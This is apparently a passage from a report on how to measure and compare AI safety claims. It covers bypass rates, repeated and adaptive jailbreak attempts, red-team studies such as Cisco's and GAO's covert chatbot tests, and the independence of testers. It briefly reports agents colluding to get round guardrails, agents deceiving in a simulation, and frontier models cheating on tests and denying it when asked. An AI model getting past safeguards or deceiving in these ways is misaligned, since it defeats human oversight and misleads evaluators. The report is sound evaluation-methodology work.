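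The proper method is a non-inferiority test. The evaluator chooses a margin *δ*, the largest increase in risk that still counts as "no worse". System S passes if the upper end of the interval for *s* − *b* is below *δ*. In the example, it passes with a margin of 2 percentage points and fails with a margin of 0.5. But if the baseline fails 1% of the time, a margin of 2 points means that a system failing three times as often still counts as "no worse". If both systems truly fail 1% of the time, showing that S is no worse within a margin of 0.5 points takes about 6,200 independent tasks per system, more than are needed to detect a halving of the failure rate.

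Evaluators should set the margin before they see the results, and it should depend on the harm. A hospital might accept an increase of 0.5 percentage points in badly worded reminders but no measurable increase in wrong doses. Anthropic's article states no margin, though the difference for dangerous commands, 89% against 13.6%, would satisfy any margin. The article also reports that 2.4% of Auto Mode sessions flagged for review contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, against 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval. It doesn't give the number of sessions, so a reader can't calculate a confidence interval for either percentage.

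### When models act as a group

A trial has so far meant one run of one system on one task. That definition becomes awkward when several agents act together for days, because one run can contain thousands of actions.

*AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) describes eight simulations with leading models that Emergence AI reported in September 2026. The study found that AI agents can easily team up to get round safety restrictions. One clear case is enough to prove that agents can do this. But any estimate of how often they do it, or comparison of rates between groups of models, has a sample size of eight, however many agents and messages each simulation contained. Even if a group of agents stayed within its limits in all eight, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 31%.

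*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same company, shows why counting actions would mislead. It placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents could talk, trade and vote on rules. They could also steal, punch and commit arson, which the rules forbade. Four of the towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth town mixed the four models.

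The agents in the mixed town committed 237 violations. Two agents running on Gemini 3 Flash committed 216 of them, and a third agent on the same model committed 3. Agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast committed violations in 0.4% of their actions in the mixed town, compared with 4.6% in the town where every agent ran on Grok.

That drop looks certain if each action counts as a trial. The mixed town had 10 violations in 2,277 actions, with an interval of about 0.2% to 0.8%. But those actions came from three agents in one town, and a fight on the second day can affect everything that follows. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the agents around it. If that is right, agents in the same town are not independent, so the whole town is the trial and the comparison is one town against one town. The researchers ran each set-up several times and saw the same broad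 pattern, but they report numbers from one representative run of each and make no statistical claims about which model is better.

When each trial is a whole group, a comparison needs several groups on each side. Suppose an evaluator ranks all the runs from safest to most dangerous, and every run of System S ranks as safer than every run of Model B. The p-value is 0.33 with two runs of each, 0.10 with three, and 0.03 with four. Reaching significance this way therefore takes at least eight runs in total, and with only eight, the separation must be perfect.

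If System S starts each task fresh, as many multi-model products do, each task is one trial, however many model calls it involves. But if its models keep a shared memory between tasks, an early mistake can spread to later ones, so the tasks are not independent trials. The evaluator then has to restart the system several times and compare the restarts.

### The best of many comparisons

Akkil and colleagues scored their towns on eleven indicators, and the ranking depended on the indicator. The town of Claude agents had no violent crime, theft or arson in 15 days. It also had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits while hiding the ones it had. The researchers published all eleven indicators, but a seller could have published only the one that suited it, advertising the Claude town as the safest or a rival model's town as the most honest.

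Choice of this kind also makes luck look like a result. Suppose System S is exactly as safe as five rival models, and the seller compares it with each of them in four categories of harm. That makes 20 comparisons. If they are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Half of the false positives will favour the rivals, but there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will favour System S. If one does, the seller can advertise a significant improvement over a named model in a named category and leave out the other 19 comparisons.

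The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a p-value has to be below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. The result of 25 failures against 5 in 500 independent trials would still be significant, but 5 against 0 in 20 trials would not. A reader can apply the correction only if the seller discloses how many comparisons it made, including unfavorable ones.

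A developer who checks the results after every 100 trials and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05 has five chances of a false positive in 500 trials, which raises the overall risk from 5% to about 14%. Some statistical methods allow these early checks by setting a stricter threshold for each one. Without such a method, the developer should write down the main comparison, the number of trials and the margin before the first run, and report that comparison whatever the result.

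## How hard the testers tried to make the system fail

More trials make the measured failure rate more precise, but they don't make the test harder. If testers sent System S 500 blunt requests and it failed on 5 of them, the 1% rate could mean System S is hard to break or that nobody tried very hard. Claude Code's Auto Mode withstood every attempt in its commissioned test, but a researcher later succeeded with a different attack.

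Elicitation effort is the time, skill, attempts, tools and access that testers use to try to make a system fail. It affects results even when nobody plays an attacker. For example, if an evaluator keeps adjusting a simulated workplace until an agent misbehaves, an evaluator who stopped sooner would have reported a lower risk rate for the same agent.

### The parts of elicitation effort

A seller who publishes a bypass rate should describe the effort behind it in enough detail for someone else to spend the same amount. That description has seven parts:

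- Attempts per task, and whether a single success is enough for the task to count as broken.
- Turns of conversation. A tester who sends one message can't build on the reply.
- Time, in hours of work per task and in total.
- Expertise, both in the subject of the requests and in breaking AI models.
- Money, including prizes, subscriptions and the price of model calls.
- Automated tools, such as an AI model that writes and revises the attempts.
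- Knowledge of the system, for instance whether the testers know that a checking model exists and can see when it blocks something.

One part of the testing effort can often replace another. Money buys automated attempts, and an expert may do in an hour what takes a beginner a week. A large number of prompts, however, can't replace the other parts. AILuminate, a safety test from the industry group MLCommons, has more than 43,000 prompts, but Cisco points out that each is a single message with a single reply. Such a test covers many topics and puts very little pressure on the system in any of them.

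### The effect of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. A tester who makes *k* attempts breaks the task unless every attempt fails, so

chance of breaking the task = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 1% and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. That assumes every task has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt. An average bypass rate of 1% could also mean that one task in a hundred always fails and the other 99 never do, in which case 100 attempts still break only 1% of the tasks. The table shows these two cases and one in between.

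| Attempts per task | Every task fails 1% of the time | One task in 10 fails 10% of the time, the rest never | One task in 100 always fails, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10% | 1% |

All three systems would have a bypass rate of 1% on one attempt, but an attacker who kept trying would find the system in the second column far easier to break than the one in the last column.

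The number of attempts testers make at each task can reverse a comparison. Suppose System S has a 0.2% chance of failing on each attempt at any task, while Model B always fails on 1% of tasks and never on the others. On one attempt, System S has an 80% lower bypass rate. After five attempts the rates are about equal, and after 100 attempts testers have broken 18% of the tasks on System S and still only 1% on Model B. A multi-model system could plausibly behave like System S if its router sends the same request to a different model each time, because every repeat is a new chance of reaching a model that complies.

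Unequal numbers of attempts can also create an apparent difference where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues criticised one study for this. A method that worked only 0.6% of the time would have reached the study's reported 89% success rate with 392 independent tries.

To find out how a system responds to repetition, an evaluator has to repeat the attempts and record the result for each task. If a tester made *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeeded, the standard estimate of the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

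1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C again counts the ways to choose. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, the estimate for 5 attempts is 45%. (Putting 10% into the simpler formula gives 41%, which on average is a little too low.) The estimate works only for values of *k* up to *n*. Nobody can calculate the result of 1,000 attempts from 20 without assuming something about the attempts that nobody made.

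Some products limit repeated attempts by suspending accounts that send too many suspicious requests. This is a real protection, so the evaluator should leave it on and report how many attempts it allowed.

### A curve of success against effort

Because the bypass rate depends on effort, reporting it at several levels of effort is better than reporting it at one. An effort curve shows the testers' total effort so far on the horizontal axis, in attempts, hours or dollars, and the share of tasks they have broken by then on the vertical axis. These invented results use hours as the measure of effort.

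| Hours spent per task | Tasks broken on Model B | Tasks broken on System S | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 80% |
| 4 | 12% | 5% | 58% |
| 16 | 25% | 12% | 52% |
| 64 | 40% | 25% | 38% |

A seller who stopped testing after an hour could correctly advertise an 80% reduction, and a rival who tested for 64 hours could correctly reply that the reduction is 38%. In this example, testers need four times as long to reach 5%, 12% or 25% on System S as on Model B. Because that ratio is the same at all three levels, it summarizes this table better than any of the four reductions, though real curves will seldom be so regular.

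FAR.AI's leaderboard also sets a level of success and reports the effort needed to reach it, in this case the cost of breaking each model reliably. This suits a buyer who has some idea of the attackers it faces. A shop worried about bored customers needs to know what happens in the first ten minutes, while a bank that expects organised criminals needs results from the high-effort end of the curve, where there is usually the least evidence because testing costs the most.

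When testers give up on a task after 64 hours, the correct entry is "not broken within 64 hours". Averaging only the successful attempts can mislead. For example, if ten testers all break Model B, in six hours on average, but only four of them break System S, in five hours on average, the averages make System S look weaker, even though the other six testers are still trying after 24 hours. The median is safer here. For System S it is more than 24 hours, because over half the testers had not succeeded by then.

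### Cisco's tests with single messages and conversations

Cisco's May 2026 study shows how much a ranking can change with the form of the test. It covers 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, counting one model twice because Cisco ran it in two settings. Cisco sent each model the same 2,006 single messages, 30,090 in all. It also made 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, in which the attacker could change its approach after each reply.

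Bypass rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. The table lists the models whose two rates can be compared exactly from the study's text.

| | Single messages | Conversations | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
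| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The other six, four Claude models and two small versions of GPT-5.4, had rates between 12.18% and 16.20% in conversations.

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest bypass rate of the 15 models on single messages and the lowest in conversations. OpenAI could therefore use the study's single-message results to advertise that GPT-5.4 has a 92% lower bypass rate than Nova 2 Lite, and Amazon could use the same study's conversation results to advertise that Nova 2 Lite has a 68% lower bypass rate than GPT-5.4.

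Extra effort can't fully explain the change in each row, because the rates for the three Nova models fell. An attacker who may send several messages can always send just one, so a longer conversation with the same attack should not make a model harder to break. The Nova rates fell because the two tests used different attacks. Cisco chose its prompts partly for their high success rates, and some of the single messages may have suited the Nova models' weaknesses. The choice of attacks probably also contributed to the rises for Gemini and GPT-5.4. To isolate the effect of conversation, Cisco would have had to start from the same requests in both tests and let the attacker continue in only one of them.

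The narrow gaps in the ranking are also uncertain. Each model faced about 466 attacks in conversations, of which Nova 2 Lite failed about 37 and Claude Opus 4.5 about 52. Even if the attacks were all independent, the p-value for that difference would be about 0.1. But they came from only 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model with nearly five attacks in each, so the evidence that Nova 2 Lite is safer than Opus 4.5 is even weaker. Nova 2 Lite's lead over GPT-5.4 is large enough to hold up after correcting for this grouping.

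The most useful comparison is between two runs of the same test on Grok 4.1 Fast that differed only in whether reasoning was on. In conversations, the bypass rate was 43.47% with reasoning on and 88.30% with it off, a difference of 44.83 percentage points. On single messages the difference was about 10 points, so a tester who used only single messages would have seen less than a quarter of the gap.

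Grok's reasoning setting would greatly affect any comparison that used Grok as the baseline. A multi-model system with a bypass rate of 17.7% in these conversations would be 80% safer than Grok with reasoning off, but 59% safer than Grok with reasoning on.

Cisco also sorted the conversations into five families of attack. Averaged over all the models, the rates for these families ranged only from about 20% to 30%. But within each family, the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points, and even models with low overall rates did noticeably worse against some families than others. A team that knows only one way to attack may therefore miss a model's weakest point, however many hours it works. Cisco recommends that developers publish a rate for each family, and that companies review any model whose two overall rates differ by more than 15 points, as they did for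 eight of the 15 models.

The study has limits that matter for multi-model claims. Cisco tested models without the filters, standing instructions and checking models that a finished product may have, and it reused existing verdicts on which attacks succeeded instead of judging the replies again. Cisco also sells AI security products, such as Cisco AI Defense, and says on its blog that the findings inform them. It concludes there that if no model is safe in long conversations, protection has to come from outside the model. That may be right, but the study offers no evidence for it because Cisco did not test any outside protection. A checking model that reads one message at a time might do no better in a long conversation than the model it checks.

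### Refusal rates in system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document describing the model and its safety tests, reports that the model refused all 150 malicious coding requests. Outside researchers then used another AI model as an auditor that could hold conversations of up to 30 turns and change its approach as it went. In that audit, Opus 4.5 wrote working attack code of a kind that Anthropic's rules forbid.

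The two results are compatible because the system card describes responses to a fixed list of requests, while the audit looked for any way to make the system fail. A 100% refusal rate on 150 requests would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2%, even on requests just like those, and it would give no upper bound on the failure rate later in a conversation.

The audit also missed some failures. The researchers' second tool, which searched for single messages that reliably caused a failure, found many invented facts and citations that the conversational auditor had mostly missed. For some models, Anthropic's own tests had revealed faults that neither tool found. More effort with one method may therefore not find what another method would, which is a reason to vary the methods as well as the hours.

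### GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 2026 and published in November, reports that all four gave information that could help someone plan an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards responded at some point, for instance by refusing or suspending an account, but the testers got past all of them with common techniques.

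Stating the effort in hours makes the result easy to understand. According to Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, the testers planned to stop once a platform had produced potentially workable information, or after 24 working hours without any. They posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prewritten prompts from published sources, which failed on all four platforms, and succeeded only when they improvised in response to each system's answers. If GAO had stopped after the prewritten prompts, it would have reported that all four platforms withstood the testing.

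GAO's tests can't rank the platforms. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO randomly gave each platform one of two scenarios, ran each test once and did not reveal which platform produced which result. GAO also warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), and all four companies said their products had improved since the tests.

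Four successes in four tests are strong evidence that such failures were not rare at the time, but weak evidence of exactly how common they were. The true success rate of tests like these could have been as low as 47%, by the same reasoning that gives an upper bound after zero failures.

OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy, Brinsa reports, but GAO counted the test as a success for the attacker. FedScoop describes a similar disagreement over more than 300 prompts to one company's model. The company said that a third of the replies were harmless answers, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. GAO's Kevin Walsh answered that the testers still got what they wanted.

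When an attacker is persistent, the outcome of the whole conversation matters more than the share of harmful replies, and the two can improve by very different amounts. Suppose each of 325 replies independently has about a 0.9% chance of being harmful. If the attacker needs only one harmful reply, the attempt succeeds 95% of the time, and cutting the rate per reply by 80% lowers this to 45%. If the attacker needs three, the same cut lowers the chance of success from 58% to about 2%. A seller who reports an 80% reduction per reply should therefore also report how many complete attempts succeeded.

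Short tests can produce different results for the same products. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots with questions from people who seemed to be planning violence. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses, while Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. Claude was also one of the four platforms whose safeguards GAO got past. The dates and tasks differed, and probably the model versions too, so the two results don't measure how much Claude's behaviour changes under pressure. But they show that a chatbot can discourage most violent requests in one test and still fail against a patient tester in another.

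### Attacks made for one system and replayed on another

GAO's testers adapted to each platform separately. It takes less work to develop attacks on the baseline, save the ones that work and replay them on the new system. This favours the new system, because the saved attacks were all selected for working on the baseline and none was designed for the new system.

In a hypothetical test, one team spends two hours on each of 100 tasks trying to make Model B fail, then does the same with System S. It then tries the attacks it developed against each product on the other.

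| | Tasks broken on Model B | Tasks broken on System S |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks developed against Model B | 50 | 10 |
| Attacks developed against System S | 20 | 40 |

The seller of System S could report the top row, where System S's bypass rate is 80% lower. The maker of Model B could report the bottom row, where Model B's rate is 50% lower. The fair comparison uses the attacks made for each system. Those attacks broke Model B on 50 tasks and System S on 40, so System S's bypass rate is 20% lower.

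Adaptive testing means changing each attempt based on how the system responded to earlier ones. Testers can adapt within one conversation, as in Cisco's study, or carry what they learn from one conversation into the next. The second takes longer but is closer to what a determined attacker does. It matters especially for a multi-model system, because testers may need many conversations to work out which component is stopping them. FAR.AI found that layered safeguards were much weaker against attacks designed for them, which is a reason not to rely on replayed attacks when testing multi-model systems.

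Scores on fixed attacks may also partly reflect a model's general ability. Cisco cites an analysis by Ren and colleagues, who found that scores on many safety tests, including tests with fixed attacks, rise with general ability, while scores on tests in which the attacker adapts depend on it much less. If System S has a more capable main model than Model B, some of its lead on a fixed set of attacks may come from that ability rather than from better protection.

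Replaying old attacks can still show something narrower, which is whether the product stops people who copy a public attack without changing it. Many people will do this once an attack becomes public, so a buyer may want to know the result. The seller only has to say that the rate covers known attacks developed on another system.

### Equal effort against unlike systems

When both products get adaptive testing, evaluators must still decide whether to give each the same amount of time or the same number of attempts. Suppose Model B replies in 5 seconds and System S, which consults several models, takes 60. In an hour, a tester who waits for every reply can make 720 attempts on Model B but only 60 on System S. Making 720 attempts on System S would take twelve hours.

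Giving testers equal hours or equal numbers of attempts on each system can be reasonable, depending on the attacker. Slowness protects against a person typing at a keyboard, so equal hours suit that threat. It offers little protection against someone who runs hundreds of conversations at once, so for that attacker the evaluator should compare equal numbers of attempts or equal spending. Equal spending can still buy unequal numbers of attempts. If an attempt costs 5 cents on Model B and 50 cents on System S, $300 buys 6,000 attempts on Model B and 600 on System S.

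Testers' knowledge is harder to equalise because people have attacked the well-known models for years and shared what they learned, whereas a new multi-model product may have no such history. In that case, testers start with an advantage against Model B, so System S will look safer at first, and part of its lead may disappear as people become familiar with it. The evaluator can reduce this advantage by giving testers a description of System S's components and a practice period that doesn't count towards the result. If testers can see when a checking model blocks a request, they should also be able to see when Model B's own filter blocks one.

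A critic could object that trying to match effort across two systems is hopeless, because equal effort has no exact definition. One person's hour of work isn't equal to another's, nobody can measure expertise on a common scale, and a technique that works on one system may be useless against the other. If so, any claim that two systems faced the same effort is partly a matter of opinion.

A comparison can be informative even if the testing effort was not exactly equal. The evaluator can fix the budgets before testing starts and report the results at equal hours, equal attempts and equal cost. If System S does better on all three, the choice of measure hardly matters. If it does better at equal hours but worse at equal attempts, the seller should say so, and the buyer can decide which kind of attacker is more likely. The effort curve also shows how large a mismatch in effort would have to be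 to explain the gap. In the table of hours, testers would have had to work four times as effectively on Model B as on System S for that difference alone to produce the gap. That is possible if experts attacked Model B and beginners attacked System S, but not if the teams were similar.

To account for differences in skill between teams, a crossed design has each team attack both products. Half the teams start with Model B and half with System S, because what they learn on the first product may help them with the second. Here are two teams of very different ability, each with 100 tasks per product.

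| | Tasks broken on Model B | Tasks broken on System S |
|---|---|---|
| Team of experts | 30 | 15 |
| Team of beginners | 10 | 5 |

Both teams broke System S half as often as Model B. If the experts had attacked only Model B and the beginners only System S, the result would have been 30 against 5, an 83% reduction. With the teams swapped, it would have been 10 against 15, and System S would have looked 50% worse. Having each team attack both systems removes the effect of their different skill levels, without any need to measure expertise.

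Two teams are still a small sample. In a test of whether other teams would find the same difference, each team counts as one comparison, however many tasks it attempts. Under the paired test used for tasks, a significant result would require at least six teams, all of which break System S less often than they break Model B.

Prizes for successful breaks, like those from Gray Swan and Anthropic, give testers a reason to keep trying. Testers on a flat fee lose nothing by stopping early, and a seller's own staff may be happy to find nothing. In a comparison, the prizes should be the same for both products, but the evaluator also has to keep testers from concentrating on the easier one. If a break is worth $500 on either product and System S takes four times as long to break, sensible testers will spend their time on Model B. Testers will then find few breaks in System S partly because few of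 them tried. The evaluator can prevent this with separate prize funds and a minimum number of hours on each product, and can check that it worked by recording the hours testers actually spent on each.

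## Who ran the test and whether others can repeat it

The person who chooses the baseline, the tasks and the hours that testers spend on each product often works for the seller. Sellers therefore like to describe their tests as independent, but "independent" can refer to at least four arrangements, each of which protects a buyer against different problems.

### Four meanings of "independent"

Some developers run the test themselves but use public tasks. They can't have written the tasks to suit their product, and a sceptic can run the same tasks again. But the developers still configure both products and decide which run to report, and they may also change the tasks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) mention in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a public test, with open-ended ones to make it harder and more realistic. This may have improved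 the test, but readers who don't know about the change will compare scores that measure different things.

A developer can instead pay an outside firm to run the test. If the firm keeps its tasks secret, as Trajectory Labs did when it tested Claude Code for Anthropic, the developer can't tune its product to them. But the developer usually still sets the scope and may be free to hide a bad result. The firm may also want the developer to hire it again. A buyer can ask whether, before the first trial, the developer promised to publish the result whatever it was.

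Outsiders with special access can examine outputs that customers never see. In System S, these would include the main model's drafts and the checking model's verdicts. Without these outputs, nobody can tell whether the checking model stopped a dangerous action or the main model never attempted one.

The developer may limit what these outsiders can publish. In August 2026, the research organisations METR and Redwood reported on an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR (2026), OpenAI agreed in advance to let both organisations describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

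Sometimes an outside reviewer assesses a report without repeating the experiments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published METR's independent review alongside the report. Such a review can find weak reasoning, but it can't show whether repeating the experiments would give the same results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which assesses AI companies, calls the industry's external reviews "far from independent".

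In the fourth arrangement, people repeat the test as ordinary customers, without the developer's help. The developer can't prepare a special version for them or veto their findings. GAO covertly tested four chatbots this way, although it was not repeating anyone's comparison. Such testers can't see inside the product, and the provider may suspend their accounts. They may also have interests of their own. For example, if the maker of Model B repeats the test of System S, a rival of the seller has influence over the result.

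The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no competing product to sell, tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

### Three ways to repeat a test

Rerunning the same code on the same tasks can reveal programming mistakes, copying errors and lucky results, but not whether the tasks favour one product, because the rerun would repeat any such bias.

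Repeating the protocol on new tasks can show whether the result depended on a developer tuning its product on the original ones. The replicator writes tasks that neither developer has tuned its product on, following the same rules and using the same judge. This will still miss faults in the protocol itself, such as a judge that overlooks a whole class of failures. Finding those faults requires another method, such as asking people to attack both products instead of replaying stored prompts.

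In these invented results, three teams check the claim about System S.

| | Failures of Model B | Failures of System S | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's test | 25 in 500 | 5 in 500 | 80% |
| Same code and tasks | 24 in 500 | 6 in 500 | 75% |
| Same protocol, new tasks | 25 in 500 | 15 in 500 | 40% |
| Human attackers who adapt | 40 in 100 | 30 in 100 | 25% |

The rerun gives almost the same result, so a coding error or a lucky run is unlikely to explain the 80%. The smaller reduction on new tasks suggests that the seller tuned System S on the original ones. The human attackers found an even smaller advantage, perhaps because System S is better at stopping stored attacks than new ones.

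The difference between 80% and 40% could still be luck. To check, let *r* be System S's risk rate divided by Model B's, and let *v* be the quantity under the square root in the confidence interval for that ratio. Then

*z* = (ln *r*₂ − ln *r*₁) ÷ √(*v*₁ + *v*₂)

The seller's test has an *r*₁ of 0.2 and a *v*₁ of 0.236, and the new tasks have an *r*₂ of 0.6 and a *v*₂ of 0.103. This gives a *z* of 1.9 and a p-value of 0.06, so the two tests do not clearly contradict each other.

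Combining the seller's test with the new tasks gives 50 failures for the baseline and 20 for System S, a reduction of 60% with an interval of 33% to 76%. But if the seller published its test only because the result was good, including it will make the reduction look too large. The new tasks alone give an interval of −12% to 68%, which includes zero, so they don't show that System S is safer.

Replicators should therefore plan for a smaller improvement than the seller advertises. Detecting a fall from 5% to 3% takes about 1,500 independent tasks per system. If the real fall is to 3%, a replicator who trusts the seller's figure and runs only the 280 tasks needed to detect a fall from 5% to 1% would have less than a one in four chance of a significant result.

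### What a replicator needs from the seller

To repeat a test of a multi-model system, a replicator needs:

- The pool of models and the routing rules, including what happens when a model is unavailable.
- The version and settings of each model in the system and of the baseline, with the dates of the test.
- The prompts, including the instructions that the models in the system give one another.
- The judge's instructions and, if the judge is an AI model, its version.
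- The raw transcripts, including drafts, blocked actions and tool calls. A model can pass a task by exploiting a loophole, a problem that NIST discusses in its work on evaluations, and the final score alone won't reveal this.
- The trials that the seller excluded, with the reason for each.
- The rule for when to stop testing, and when the seller wrote it.

Excluding trials can hide failures that only a multi-model system has. Suppose the seller ran System S on 520 tasks and dropped 20 as "technical errors" because the checking model didn't reply in time. In 10 of those 20, the software let a harmful action through without the check. The seller reports 5 failures in 500 trials, but a customer would have experienced 15 in 520. If Model B's failure rate is still 5%, counting the dropped trials lowers System S's reduction in failures from 80% to 42%.

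If a seller refuses to disclose the routing rules, outsiders with access to both products can still test whether System S is safer than Model B, but they can't test the seller's explanation for the difference. That would take an ablation.

### Frozen snapshots and logged runs

Even with all this information, other people can't repeat a test of a hosted system exactly. Hosted models run on their providers' computers and may answer the same request differently each time, and providers can change or withdraw them.

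A frozen snapshot is a dated version of a model that the provider promises not to change. It allows a close but not identical repetition, because the replies still vary. If a system uses six hosted models, and each has an independent 80% chance of remaining available and unchanged for a year, the chance that all six will is only 26%. Open-weight models are easier to preserve because replicators can keep a copy, but they also need the router and the software that connects the models.

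Full logs of the test runs, with every message between the user, the models and their tools, remain useful after the system is no longer available. Outsiders can use them to recount the failures, apply a different judge and look for undisclosed exclusions. They can also replay one component. For example, they could have a copy of the main model check the main model's saved drafts, to see whether it blocks as many dangerous ones as the original checking model did.

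A reader can't tell from a log how the system would have responded to a different attack. If a tester changes the third message in a conversation, the saved fourth message no longer applies. The seller could also leave out embarrassing runs, so it is better for an outsider to collect the logs during the test.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested those four models. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the exercise is now interesting mainly for its method.

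Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models because these would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore don't show how safe the finished products were. OpenAI tested the Claude models through a public developer interface, usually with reasoning turned on. It warned that the comparison was not exact, because it knew its own models much better and had different access to them.

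Neither company's models were safest on every test. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user contradicted them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to make models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. In Anthropic's tests, o3 was the most robust of the four models, and the other three were more willing to help with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

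OpenAI's report is most useful where it explains why some of its own scores are misleading. In one jailbreak test of roughly 1,200 prompts (60 questions with about 20 variations each), the Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the apparent errors and concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the automatic judge. It often misgraded replies that declined or redirected a request without refusing outright, and did so more with Claude. This finding is fairly credible because it reduces OpenAI's own lead.

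Another test replayed attack conversations that people had developed against OpenAI's models. The Claude models did better than o3, which OpenAI expected because nobody had designed the attacks for Claude. In the same test, a system prompt told the models to speak only in poems, and all of them dropped the poetry when a simulated user described a medical emergency. This counted as a failure, although OpenAI considers it the right behaviour.

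OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's models as an outsider with special access, but also as a rival with a stake in the result. Both published their findings, so a reader can compare two reports from companies with opposite interests. Anthropic's team cautioned that "the science of alignment evaluations is new and far from mature", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*.

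The 2026 study of simulated workplaces by Lynch and colleagues covered models from several companies, including Anthropic. Its five authors came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisations Theorem and MATS, and two of them worked at Anthropic. A permanent outside tester could avoid some of these conflicts of interest.

### Gray Swan as an outside tester

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. The tracker covers nine areas of risk, from chemical weapons to bias, and draws on 19 public competitions with 8.5 million conversations and over $1 million in prizes. Gray Swan promises to publish every result and lets anyone reuse the data. The number of tests varies by model, with 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8 for Gemini 4 Neon, so buyers can compare two models fairly only on the tests they share.

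Some of the differences are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and keeps editorial control of the results, according to Faisal and to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But it also sells AI developers private evaluations, with findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", according to its page *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. Its *Research-First AI Security* says it sells security software to AI labs and other businesses too. Some of the companies it ranks may therefore be its customers.

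Gray Swan is also developing 12 further tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL still had the worst result of any model tested for indirect prompt injection. Attackers had a 94.3% chance of breaking it within 15 attempts. One result can't prove that Gray Swan is impartial, but this one is evidence against favouritism towards Nvidia.

The tracker publishes one report per model, and the Artificial Analysis index and FAR.AI's leaderboard also list results by model. They may test some multi-model systems without labelling them as such, since a hosted model can have classifiers around it. But a product such as Fugu or Polaris, which combines several models, has no obvious place in a list of single models, so none of the three offers a ready-made check on a claim that such a product is safer than the models inside it.

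A tracker that scores AI models would be well suited to running an independent test. It may already have scores for many of the models in a seller's pool, so testing the complete system on the same private items would show whether it is safer than the best of them. The tracker would have to record the test date and the models in the pool, and repeat the test when the pool had changed substantially or much time had passed.

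### Standards for reporting and outside assessment

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, and so far it covers only those related to chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in 2025 in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It consists of 28 questions about a published report. Some apply only if people did the grading, and others only if an AI model did.

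Many of the questions are also useful for comparing safety claims, but a multi-model comparison needs more.

| STREAM asks for | A multi-model comparison also needs |
|---|---|
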